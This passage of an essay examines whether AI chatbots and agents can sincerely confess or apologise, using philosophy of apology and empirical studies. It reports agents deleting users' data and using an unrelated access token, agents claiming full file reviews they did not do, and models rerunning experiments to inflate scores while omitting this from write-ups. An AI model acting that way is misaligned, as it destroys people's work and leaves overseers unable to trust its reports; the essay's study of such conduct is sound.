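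A first step in testing a confession is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model may describe its own capabilities differently each time it gets the same prompt. Maya could copy Tuesday's conversation a hundred times and ask each copy why the agent deleted her invoices. If some copies said the agent took the invoices for duplicates, others that it was in a hurry, and others that it was careless, she would have little reason to trust any of these answers.

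Even a hundred identical answers might only reflect a habit of explaining things in a certain way. To test the explanation itself, Maya would have to rerun Monday's session with something changed, which Augustine could not do with his own past. If the agent says it took the invoices for duplicates, she could rename them so that nobody could make that mistake. If the agent still deletes them, it has given the wrong reason.

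### Avowing and reporting

The philosopher Richard Moran bases his account of self-knowledge on the observation that people rarely learn what they believe by gathering evidence about themselves. A person asked whether she believes it will rain normally looks at the sky and makes up her mind about the weather, rather than examining her own mind. When she says "I believe it will rain," she also commits herself to the claim that it will. Moran calls this kind of statement an avowal, in contrast to a report, which describes a state of mind as an observer might.

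Jane Heal, a Cambridge philosopher, explains the difference by imagining a person who can diagnose herself as reliably as a very good psychoanalyst could. This person describes her own states accurately, but she could describe somebody else's with the same kind of authority, and she need not endorse the states she describes. She might say that she evidently thinks her brother is a fool without being prepared to say that he is one.

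A confession must both report what someone did and take a stand on it. When Anna says that she took the bicycle and lied about it, she is reporting, and her report needs to be accurate. When she says that it was wrong, she also needs to stand by that judgment. "I notice that I disapprove of what I did" would be a strange thing to say to Ben, because it leaves open whether she stands by the disapproval. Explaining her reasons involves some reporting and some judgment. She can't decide now why she took the bicycle on Tuesday, but she can say whether she still thinks that being late for work was a good enough reason.

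This helps models in one way, because avowing that the deletion was wrong does not require introspection. Crane's agent would have to consider the deletion itself, including whose data it was and what Crane had asked for, and judge whether it was wrong. Models can do this fairly well, whereas their weak introspection is a serious problem for a report such as "I panicked". One could object that writing down a judgment does not commit a model to anything, and Keshet would say that a model cannot commit itself.

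Lawlor argues in *Elusive reasons* that what people say about their own attitudes has authority partly because it reliably expresses attitudes that govern their later choices and actions. This suggests a way to investigate whether a model's confession is sincere. Crane's agent wrote that it should have asked him first or found a solution that destroyed nothing. In copies of that conversation, the agent could be given another problem with credentials. If it asked before deleting anything, its statement would have expressed something that guides it. If it instead went looking for another token, the statement would have been at best an accurate comment on somebody's behaviour. A confession need not promise reform, but a speaker who says an act was wrong and then readily repeats it gives us reason to doubt the confession.

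### Admitting faults only when asked

Crane and Lemkin both got their confessions by asking questions. Helmreich's example of Jack and Jill shows what such confessions may lack. Jack avoids Jill for days, and when she confronts him, he answers all her questions about her secret correctly, mostly in one word, without apologising. Helmreich calls this the "interview apology" and thinks it fails, partly because Jack is so passive, confirming whatever Jill puts to him and taking no step towards her himself.

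Helmreich argues that even if Jill asked "Do you apologise?" and Jack's yes counted as an apology, the word "apologise" would have to add something that all the previous facts left out. He also denies that taking the initiative matters only as a sign of how strongly someone feels, since an apology would then be just another way of giving information.

The interview works well as a confession, though. Jack has admitted what he did, that he meant to do it and that it was wrong. A confession is supposed to give information, so it can succeed even if someone had to ask for it. The weakness is that the questioner has to know what to ask. Jill knew about the secret, but if Jack had also read her letters, her questions would never have brought that up. Similarly, Crane's question about why the agent had deleted the volume did not bring up the token.

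What agents disclose when nobody asks therefore matters a good deal. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) tested this by having twelve models review sets of files and report back. The test compared each report with the record of which files the agent had opened, so it required no guess about the agent's intentions. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, it misled the user by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

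Serious cases seem much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. This figure is hard to compare with Tosato's because it counts only severe cases, while Tosato's includes any undisclosed gap in a task where gaps were easy to leave.

An agent that skips a file and says nothing may have lost track of what it read. That explanation is less plausible for the agents in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better method of training models. Both struggled and then reran nearly identical experiments, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate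 their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in its final write-up only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol did not mention them. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that already knew of the human method it was supposed to match, searched the code for that method's name and then left it out of its account. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's and Sol's write-ups "weren't directly untrue". They are unsure whether the inflated scores reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

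These models could have confessed by copying a line or two from their own reasoning into the report. If a researcher had asked Fable 5 about the reruns afterwards, it might well have answered truthfully, and that answer would have been sincere if sincerity only requires believing what you say. But it would have been worth less than the same sentence in the original write-up, because the researcher would have had to find the problem first.

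### Confessing under pressure

Too much questioning can produce confessions to things that never happened. Innocent people sometimes confess to the police after long interrogations. Some only want the questioning to stop, while others come to believe they committed the crime.

The psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel produced both kinds of false confession in an experiment they published in 1996. They warned students typing letters on a computer not to touch the ALT key, because that would crash the program. The computer crashed anyway, by design, and the experimenter accused the students of pressing the key. About seven in ten signed a confession. Outside the room, an accomplice posing as another student asked what had happened, and more than a quarter of the participants said without hedging that they had hit the wrong key. A few added details of how they had done it.

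The agents that Mao and colleagues falsely blamed were in a similar position, and some of them also accepted the blame. ChatGPT similarly invented details when it explained its supposed advice about radishes.

Models probably confess falsely for different reasons than suspects do. Suspects are often exhausted or frightened and hope to go home, and there is no evidence that a model wants a conversation to end for reasons like these. A model may have learned in training to agree with people who complain. It may also treat the accusation as evidence, which is often sensible, since Maya can see her own disk and the agent may not be able to. If the agent confesses because it believes her, and she is wrong, its confession is false but sincere, like those of the students who trusted the experimenter.

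Kassin and Kiechel used an accomplice to distinguish these cases, and researchers could try something similar with models. After the agent has confessed to Maya, they could copy the conversation and have a technician ask the agent in the copy what happened, explaining that nobody is in trouble and that only the facts matter. If the agent now writes that it can find no sign of having deleted anything, it was only going along with Maya. The first confession might influence the second answer, so the researchers should remove it from the context window in some copies.

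Lemkin did nearly the reverse. He asked the Replit agent to rate the severity of what it had done on a scale of 100, and it answered 95. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, adds that Lemkin had it write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff, and argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is "a really bad idea". Forcing an admission is certainly a bad way to get information. Lemkin was able to reverse the loss, so the score of 95 reflects the tone of the conversation more than the damage.

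### The suspicion of a further motive

Even if an agent confesses accurately, unprompted and without pressure, one could still wonder what it was trying to achieve. Coetzee thinks any confession can raise this suspicion. He places confession in a sequence of transgression, confession, penitence and absolution. Absolution closes the matter and frees the person from the pressure of memory. In his view it is the goal of every confession, religious or secular, so whoever confesses also wants something from it.

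The "double thoughts" in Coetzee's title come from Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*. A disreputable ex-officer called Keller visits Prince Myshkin to confess his sins, and he really wants to become a better man. It has also occurred to him that a moving confession might make the prince more willing to lend him money. Keller can admit this second motive too, but that admission may be another way to win the prince over. *The Problems of Endless Confession* (2010) describes two ways this can go on forever. The person confessing may keep doubting his own truthfulness and never find an answer, or he may insist that his version is the truth and have to defend it against every other interpretation.

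A model may also have other motives for confessing, or something that works like them. Admitting a fault may placate the user, and it may be the kind of reply that earned good ratings in training. When the Replit agent admitted that it had "violated your explicit trust", the phrase could have been an honest description or an effective way of calming an angry customer. Asking the agent which it was would not help, because even an admission that it had been trying to calm him could be another way of calming him.

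Researchers can vary what the agent gains by confessing, so they don't have to rely on its answer. They could tell some copies of Maya's agent that she will be relieved to hear about any mistake, tell others that an admission will end the task and hand it to a competitor's system, and tell a third group that nobody will read the report. If the agent disclosed the deletion equally often in all three groups, a wish to please her would be a poor explanation. A sceptic could still object that some models might recognise the set-up as a test and behave well for that reason. The same objection could be made about Keller, and researchers can't test him under all three conditions.

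A mixed motive also does less harm to a confession than to an apology. Smith requires someone who apologises to do it for the right reasons, but Searle's condition requires only that someone who confesses believe what he says. Keller believes what he tells the prince, so by that condition his confession is sincere, and what he says about his sins can be true whether or not he gets the loan. Likewise, if Crane's agent had written that it took a token from an unrelated file and that the token still gave access to the whole account, Crane could have cancelled the token that afternoon, even if the agent had mentioned it only to please him.

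## What separates a sincere apology from a ritual one?

Keller's hope of a loan would have mattered more if he had apologised to the prince instead of confessing, because Smith's eleventh element requires the right intentions. Anna must apologise for Ben's sake, and not to keep her flat. Magnus and colleagues describe the element a little differently, as being sincerely apologetic "rather than just saying what they have been told to say". These are separate requirements, since a schoolboy who recites the headmaster's words may have no aim of his own, and a fraudster who apologises to get at someone's savings may have chosen her own words.

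A chatbot can apologise because someone told it to. Grok wrote its regretful note because a user asked for one. A shop could instruct its assistant to apologise to every customer who complains, which would make the assistant much like the bank's recording. Training is harder to classify because the context window may contain no instruction to apologise. Instead, the developer has rewarded some replies over others until apologies became likely in certain situations.

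People also learn to apologise through praise and scolding, so an apology can't be insincere merely because training produced it. What the training instilled matters more. *SaFeRDialogues* (2021) describes an early chatbot that researchers trained to take criticism gracefully, but that tended to apologise too much. In a conversation about voting equality, a user called the situation under discussion "sexist", and the chatbot apologised as if the user had criticised it. The chatbot had apparently learned that criticism calls for an apology, but not how to tell whether the criticism was aimed at it.

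Researchers could test what a model has learned about apologising by forbidding the usual words. Suppose the company tells Maya's agent never to write "sorry" or "apologise". An agent that had learned something closer to contrition would still admit the deletion, look for a backup and ask before deleting anything else, while one that had learned only a polite formula would do little of this. Passing the test would not show that the agent acted for Maya's sake. To test that, researchers would also have to vary what the agent stood to gain, as they could with a confession.

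### Teaching a child to say sorry

A child who learns to apologise because he is made to can later apologise sincerely. Suppose Leo, aged three, knocks down his sister's tower, and his father makes him say sorry. Leo says it to the floor. At five, he says it quickly because it ends the scolding. At nine, he breaks her model aeroplane while she is out, and he goes to find her and say sorry before anyone has noticed. Nobody would think less of this last apology because his father once made him say the word.

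Christopher Bennett's *What Goes On When We Apologize?* (2022) helps explain how a ritual that someone learned from others can express their own feelings. Christians who kneel in church didn't invent kneeling, but it can express their own reverence, because lowering oneself suits the thought that God is incomparably greater. Bennett speculates that over generations a ritual can also shape the emotion, until people who feel the emotion want what the ritual provides. He is writing about whole communities, but something similar may happen to Leo, who by the age of nine is troubled about the aeroplane partly because he hasn't yet said sorry.

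Like Leo, a language model learns the words of apology through approval, before it clearly has anything to express with them, and may at first use them in too many situations. But Leo disliked his sister's crying before he knew the word "sorry", and he wanted her to play with him again, so he had a concern to express when he apologized. It is disputed whether models have any such concern.

Leo also learns from his own apologies, because his sister may reject one or ask why he did it again. A model's weights stay the same after a user rejects its apology, until the developer trains it again, often using ratings from people the model never wronged.

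At twelve, Leo may apply the lesson in a dispute with his father and refuse to apologise because he thinks he was right. That would show that he no longer says sorry just because somebody wants him to. Some models can also refuse to apologise, as Claude Sonnet 5 usually did when Mao and colleagues falsely blamed it.

The comparison with a child is most misleading about fluency. Parents can judge a child's development partly by how well he apologises, but a model learns from a vast number of adult apologies before anyone trains it to be an assistant, so a well-worded apology tells us very little about its development. Trained contrition could in principle become sincere, as Leo's did, but a model's training gives us less reason to expect this than a childhood does.

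### The case for ritual

Defenders of ritual think that many apologies work without being sincere. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Relations in Public* (1971), treated apologies as a way of repairing social order. If someone treads on a stranger's foot on a bus, the stranger might take it as contempt. Saying "sorry" rules this out. In Goffman's description, the speaker splits into a part that committed the offence and a part that sides with the victim and the rule. The stranger says "that's all right", and both can move on with their dignity intact. Neither asks what the other really feels, and it would be rather rude to ask.

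Bennett (2006), in *Taking the Sincerity Out of Saying Sorry*, defends ritual apology in restorative justice, which typically brings offenders together with the people they harmed to discuss how to put things right. He argues that some versions put offenders in the humiliating position of making apologies they don't believe in to avoid worse consequences. He proposes treating the process as an apologetic ritual instead. According to a review of his later book *The Apology Ritual* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this means making the offender act "as she would were she genuinely sorry for her offence". She can then make amends without having to lie about how she feels.

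Bennett's reason is hard to apply to machines because it concerns the offender's dignity, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has any. His solution is easier to apply. Maya could require her agent to do what a sorry agent would do and stop asking whether it is sorry.

Bennett does not think that going through the motions is always enough. In the 2022 paper he imagines someone whose friend wronged them, then changed and regained their trust, but never apologised. Something still feels unfinished, so an apology must do more than show that the friend has improved. Bennett thinks it lets others resume normal relations without moral compromise, but only if it expresses real remorse. An apology also gives the victim a special right to call the offender to account, and he suggests that even a grudging one may do this. A chatbot's apology might give Maya such a right too, provided something remains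 to hold to account, such as an agent with the apology in its notes or a company that stands behind it.

In *Just Pretending*, Thaler (2012) argues that when a prime minister apologises for a historical injustice, her private remorse is irrelevant because she speaks for the state. Thaler proposes an "agent-independent" standard of sincerity, which judges such apologies by their consequences. When a state has wronged part of its own population, the test is whether the apology leads to fuller membership in the political community for those people, including legal rights, political participation and a sense of belonging.

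Thaler imagines Turkey apologising for the Armenian genocide only because of pressure from the European Union. Thaler thinks the motive would not matter if Turkey then improved the position of its Armenian citizens, but that the apology would be harmfully hypocritical if Turkey changed nothing. Thaler also thinks a state should not apologise when it can do nothing about the injustice. In 2007 a Danish minister apologised to Ireland for Viking raids more than 1,200 years earlier, and it is hard to imagine what that apology could have led to.

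"Sincere" seems the wrong word for what Thaler is measuring. A government could apologise in good faith and lose office before it passed any reforms. Its apology would have been sincere even though it failed. Still, consequences are a good measure of what an apology is worth to the people who receive it.

### Could a chatbot's apology have this worth?

Thaler's argument applies only to representatives. Thaler thinks an apology between individuals is meaningless if the person apologising pretends to be sorry for selfish reasons. But a company's chatbot could be more like a representative than a friend. If a developer authorised its agent to apologise for lost files, compensated the users and changed the settings that had allowed the loss, the apology would be part of a real improvement, whatever was happening inside the model.

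Goffman's account of everyday apologies fits chatbots less well. The passenger on the bus gives up a little standing by admitting a fault and regains it when the stranger accepts the apology. Magnus and colleagues point out that a chatbot has no social status, so it can't offer deference. A brief "sorry" may still usefully signal to a user that the chatbot won't argue.

A common objection is that these rituals mislead users about what they are dealing with. Magnus and colleagues think it is worse to encourage people to treat chatbots as able to apologise than as able to assert things, partly because apologies matter more morally. They mention the proposal that chatbots should avoid the word "I". Smith warns that victims can suffer further injury if they see more meaning in an apology than it has. Many media outlets made a similar mistake when they treated Grok's note as a statement on xAI's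 behalf, as Futurism's *Buck Stopper* reports.

A ritual apology need not deceive people who know it is a ritual. Nobody thinks the bank's recording feels sorry, and many users seem to see chatbots similarly. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked participants how human they considered chatbots, and about two thirds emphasised that chatbots lack qualities such as emotions, consciousness or autonomy.

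However, users who know this can still be misled about practical matters. The person who lost $130 might be certain that Copilot feels nothing, but still assume from "I want to help make things right" that somebody has recorded the complaint. That seems the more serious danger for ordinary errors, because a user who thinks the complaint has been recorded may not report the fault to anyone who could fix it.

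### What people respond to

Ashktorab and colleagues, who include the three researchers behind *Chatbot apologies*, also studied which apologies people prefer. Their 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user, Alice, noticed it. In one, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked solving problems. In others, it invented a journal article or got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry", the explanatory one added the cause of the mistake, and the empathic one focused on how the mistake might affect people. The same correction followed each apology.

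Overall, participants preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and liked rote ones least. But for the biased career advice they preferred the empathic apology, and for the invented article they had no clear preference. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, but 12% of those who rejected one thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. Among those who chose the rote apology, 61% liked that it was short and direct.

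The explanation for the invented article was that the chatbot generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. That explanation would fit many mistakes, so it was almost as general as a rote apology. This may be one reason it had no clear advantage.

*The Power of Apology* (Abeler, Calaki and colleagues, 2009), the customer study that Smith cites, measured what people did, not just what they preferred. A firm that sold goods on the German eBay site sent one of three emails, chosen at random, to each of 632 customers who had left a neutral or negative rating. All three emails asked the customer to withdraw the rating. Of the customers who received an apology, 45% did so, compared with 19% of those offered €2.50 and 23% of those offered €5. Customers who had paid more were less likely to accept the money, but the apology worked about equally well whatever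 the price.

The experiment does not show that the word "sorry" made the difference. The sample apology also explained that the manufacturer had delivered the wrong goods, whereas the emails offering money contained no explanation and may have looked like bribes. No group received only a request to withdraw the rating.

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, by Halperin, Ho and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment which found that money helps. Among 1.5 million Uber customers who had experienced late rides, the most effective apologies included a coupon for a future trip. Some apologies did worse than sending nothing, particularly when Uber apologised repeatedly. The two results are compatible because Uber gave its coupon along with an apology, whereas the eBay seller offered money in exchange for a favour.

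None of these effects shows that anyone was sorry. Ashktorab and colleagues wrote the chatbot's apologies themselves. The eBay seller paid an employee to send its emails, and the apology was deliberately worded to admit no guilt. Participants who thought chatbots had less agency were more likely to prefer the empathic apologies, so these probably did not appeal only to people who believed the chatbot cared.

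Recipients respond to wording, timing and tone, which a speaker can get right without being sincere. A sincere apology can also fail. Anna might mean every word but put it so clumsily that Ben gets angrier. A good reception is even weaker evidence of sincerity with language models, because developers train them using people's judgements of their replies, so their apologies would probably go down well whether or not they were sincere.

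### Five marks of a sincere apology

A ritual apology responds to an occasion, such as a complaint, whereas a sincere apology responds to a wrong. Because complaints and wrongs usually come together, a single apology rarely reveals which of them produced it. With a machine, researchers can change one and keep the other the same, which suggests five marks to look for:

1. **Real faults.** If the complaint stays the same but the system did nothing wrong, the apology should disappear.
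2. **Proportion.** If the harm is greater, the apology and the offer of repair should be greater too. Bennett notes that offering negligible amends can reveal that the offender underestimates the wrong.
3. **Specifics.** If the system did something different, its account should change accordingly and still be accurate.
4. **Varied prompts.** If the wrong stays the same, the system should apologise whether the user is furious, polite or only asking a question.
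5. **Action.** What the system does next should match what it wrote, which Ufeoshi and colleagues found was often not the case.

In *Apology and Sincerity*, Lindblom (2020) argues that sincerity is a match between words and actions, not between words and mind, which is a reason to put particular weight on action. Lindblom describes once challenging friends to prove that an apology was insincere, knowing that they could not look into anyone's mind, and later seeing this as a trick. If this account is right, a system with all five marks would have most of what sincerity requires.

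Suppose Priya asks an assistant when her visa application is due. The official page it has open gives 4 March, but the assistant tells her 14 March, and she misses the deadline. Here are two possible replies to her complaint.

An effusive assistant writes: "Priya, I am so deeply sorry. I can only imagine how devastating this must be. You trusted me and I failed you. I take full responsibility, and I promise this will never happen again."

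A plain assistant writes: "I'm sorry. I told you the deadline was 14 March, but it's listed as 4 March on the page, so you missed it because of my mistake. The office accepts late applications until Friday for an extra £40, and I've filled in the form for you to check. I won't remember this in a new chat, so I'd suggest checking any date I give you against the official page."

The effusive reply is warmer, but it would fit almost any mistake, and it includes a promise that the assistant may be unable to keep. The plain reply identifies the error and offers a remedy. Neither reply shows what the assistant would have written if Priya had misread the date herself. Researchers could find out by running each assistant 100 times on several versions of the conversation. The table gives invented results.

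| Mark | Change to the conversation | Effusive assistant | Plain assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults | The assistant gave the right date and Priya misread it | Apologises in 96 runs | Apologises in 5 |
| Proportion | The mistake was a misspelt street name, which Priya noticed at once | Calls it "devastating" in 88 | Makes a brief correction in 93 |
| Specifics | The assistant got the fee wrong, not the date | Mentions the fee in 11 | Mentions the fee in 97 |
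| Varied prompts | Priya calmly asks it to check the date again | Apologises in 9 | Apologises in 90 |
| Action | After the apology, Priya asks for another deadline | Rereads the page in 52 | Rereads the page in 95 |

With these results, the effusive assistant would mostly be responding to Priya's distress, and the plain assistant to its own mistake. But the results could have been reversed. ChatGPT's apology for its radish advice was specific but baseless, and if the plain assistant had apologised in 96 runs when Priya misread the date, the details in its apologies would count against it. If the effusive assistant had done well on all five marks, its effusiveness might just be an irritating style.

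### Why a sceptic could still disagree

The five marks can't establish that a system is able to apologise at all. A fire alarm would have something like all five if it sounded only for real fires, got louder for bigger ones, displayed the room where the fire started, didn't respond to shouting and turned on the sprinklers, but it wouldn't be sorry about anything. The marks help to distinguish sincere apologies from ritual ones only if there is already some reason to think the system can recognise what it did as a wrong.

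A sceptic who denies that language models can do this will regard the plain assistant as a very good alarm. Magnus and colleagues argue that even if a chatbot performs better after apologising, this does not indicate "a change of heart". Those who require felt remorse will not be persuaded by the table either, since it does not measure feeling.

Sceptics could add that a developer might train a model to show the five marks, which would make them one more script. The worry is serious if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. But a model that reliably apologises only for real faults, including in ordinary use, can tell real faults from supposed ones. It got that ability from training, much as Leo got some of his abilities from his father. Sceptics can still ask whether the model cares about the difference.

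### Should chatbots apologise?

Designers have to decide what chatbots should write before anyone settles this question. Magnus and colleagues think elaborate apologies might eventually be justified if chatbots could match them to real faults and the seriousness of the harm, and if users clearly understood they were dealing with a chatbot. They also suggest a better chatbot might discourage users from relying on it where it is unreliable.

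Ashktorab and colleagues recommend explanations that give context without excusing the mistake, acknowledge the harm and take clear responsibility. They also discuss adapting apologies to each user's preferences, but warn that sycophancy could interfere with this. A chatbot that learned which apology each user liked best would also get better at the ritual while making its apologies less useful as evidence of what had gone wrong.

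For now, the case for modest apologies seems stronger. A misspelt street name needs only a correction. After a more serious error, a chatbot should say what it got wrong, repair what it can and tell the user who else can help, without claiming feelings or making promises it cannot keep. It should avoid apologising repeatedly, which the Uber experiment suggests can be worse than not apologising at all. If the plain assistant gets Priya's next deadline wrong too, it should give her the visa office's phone number.
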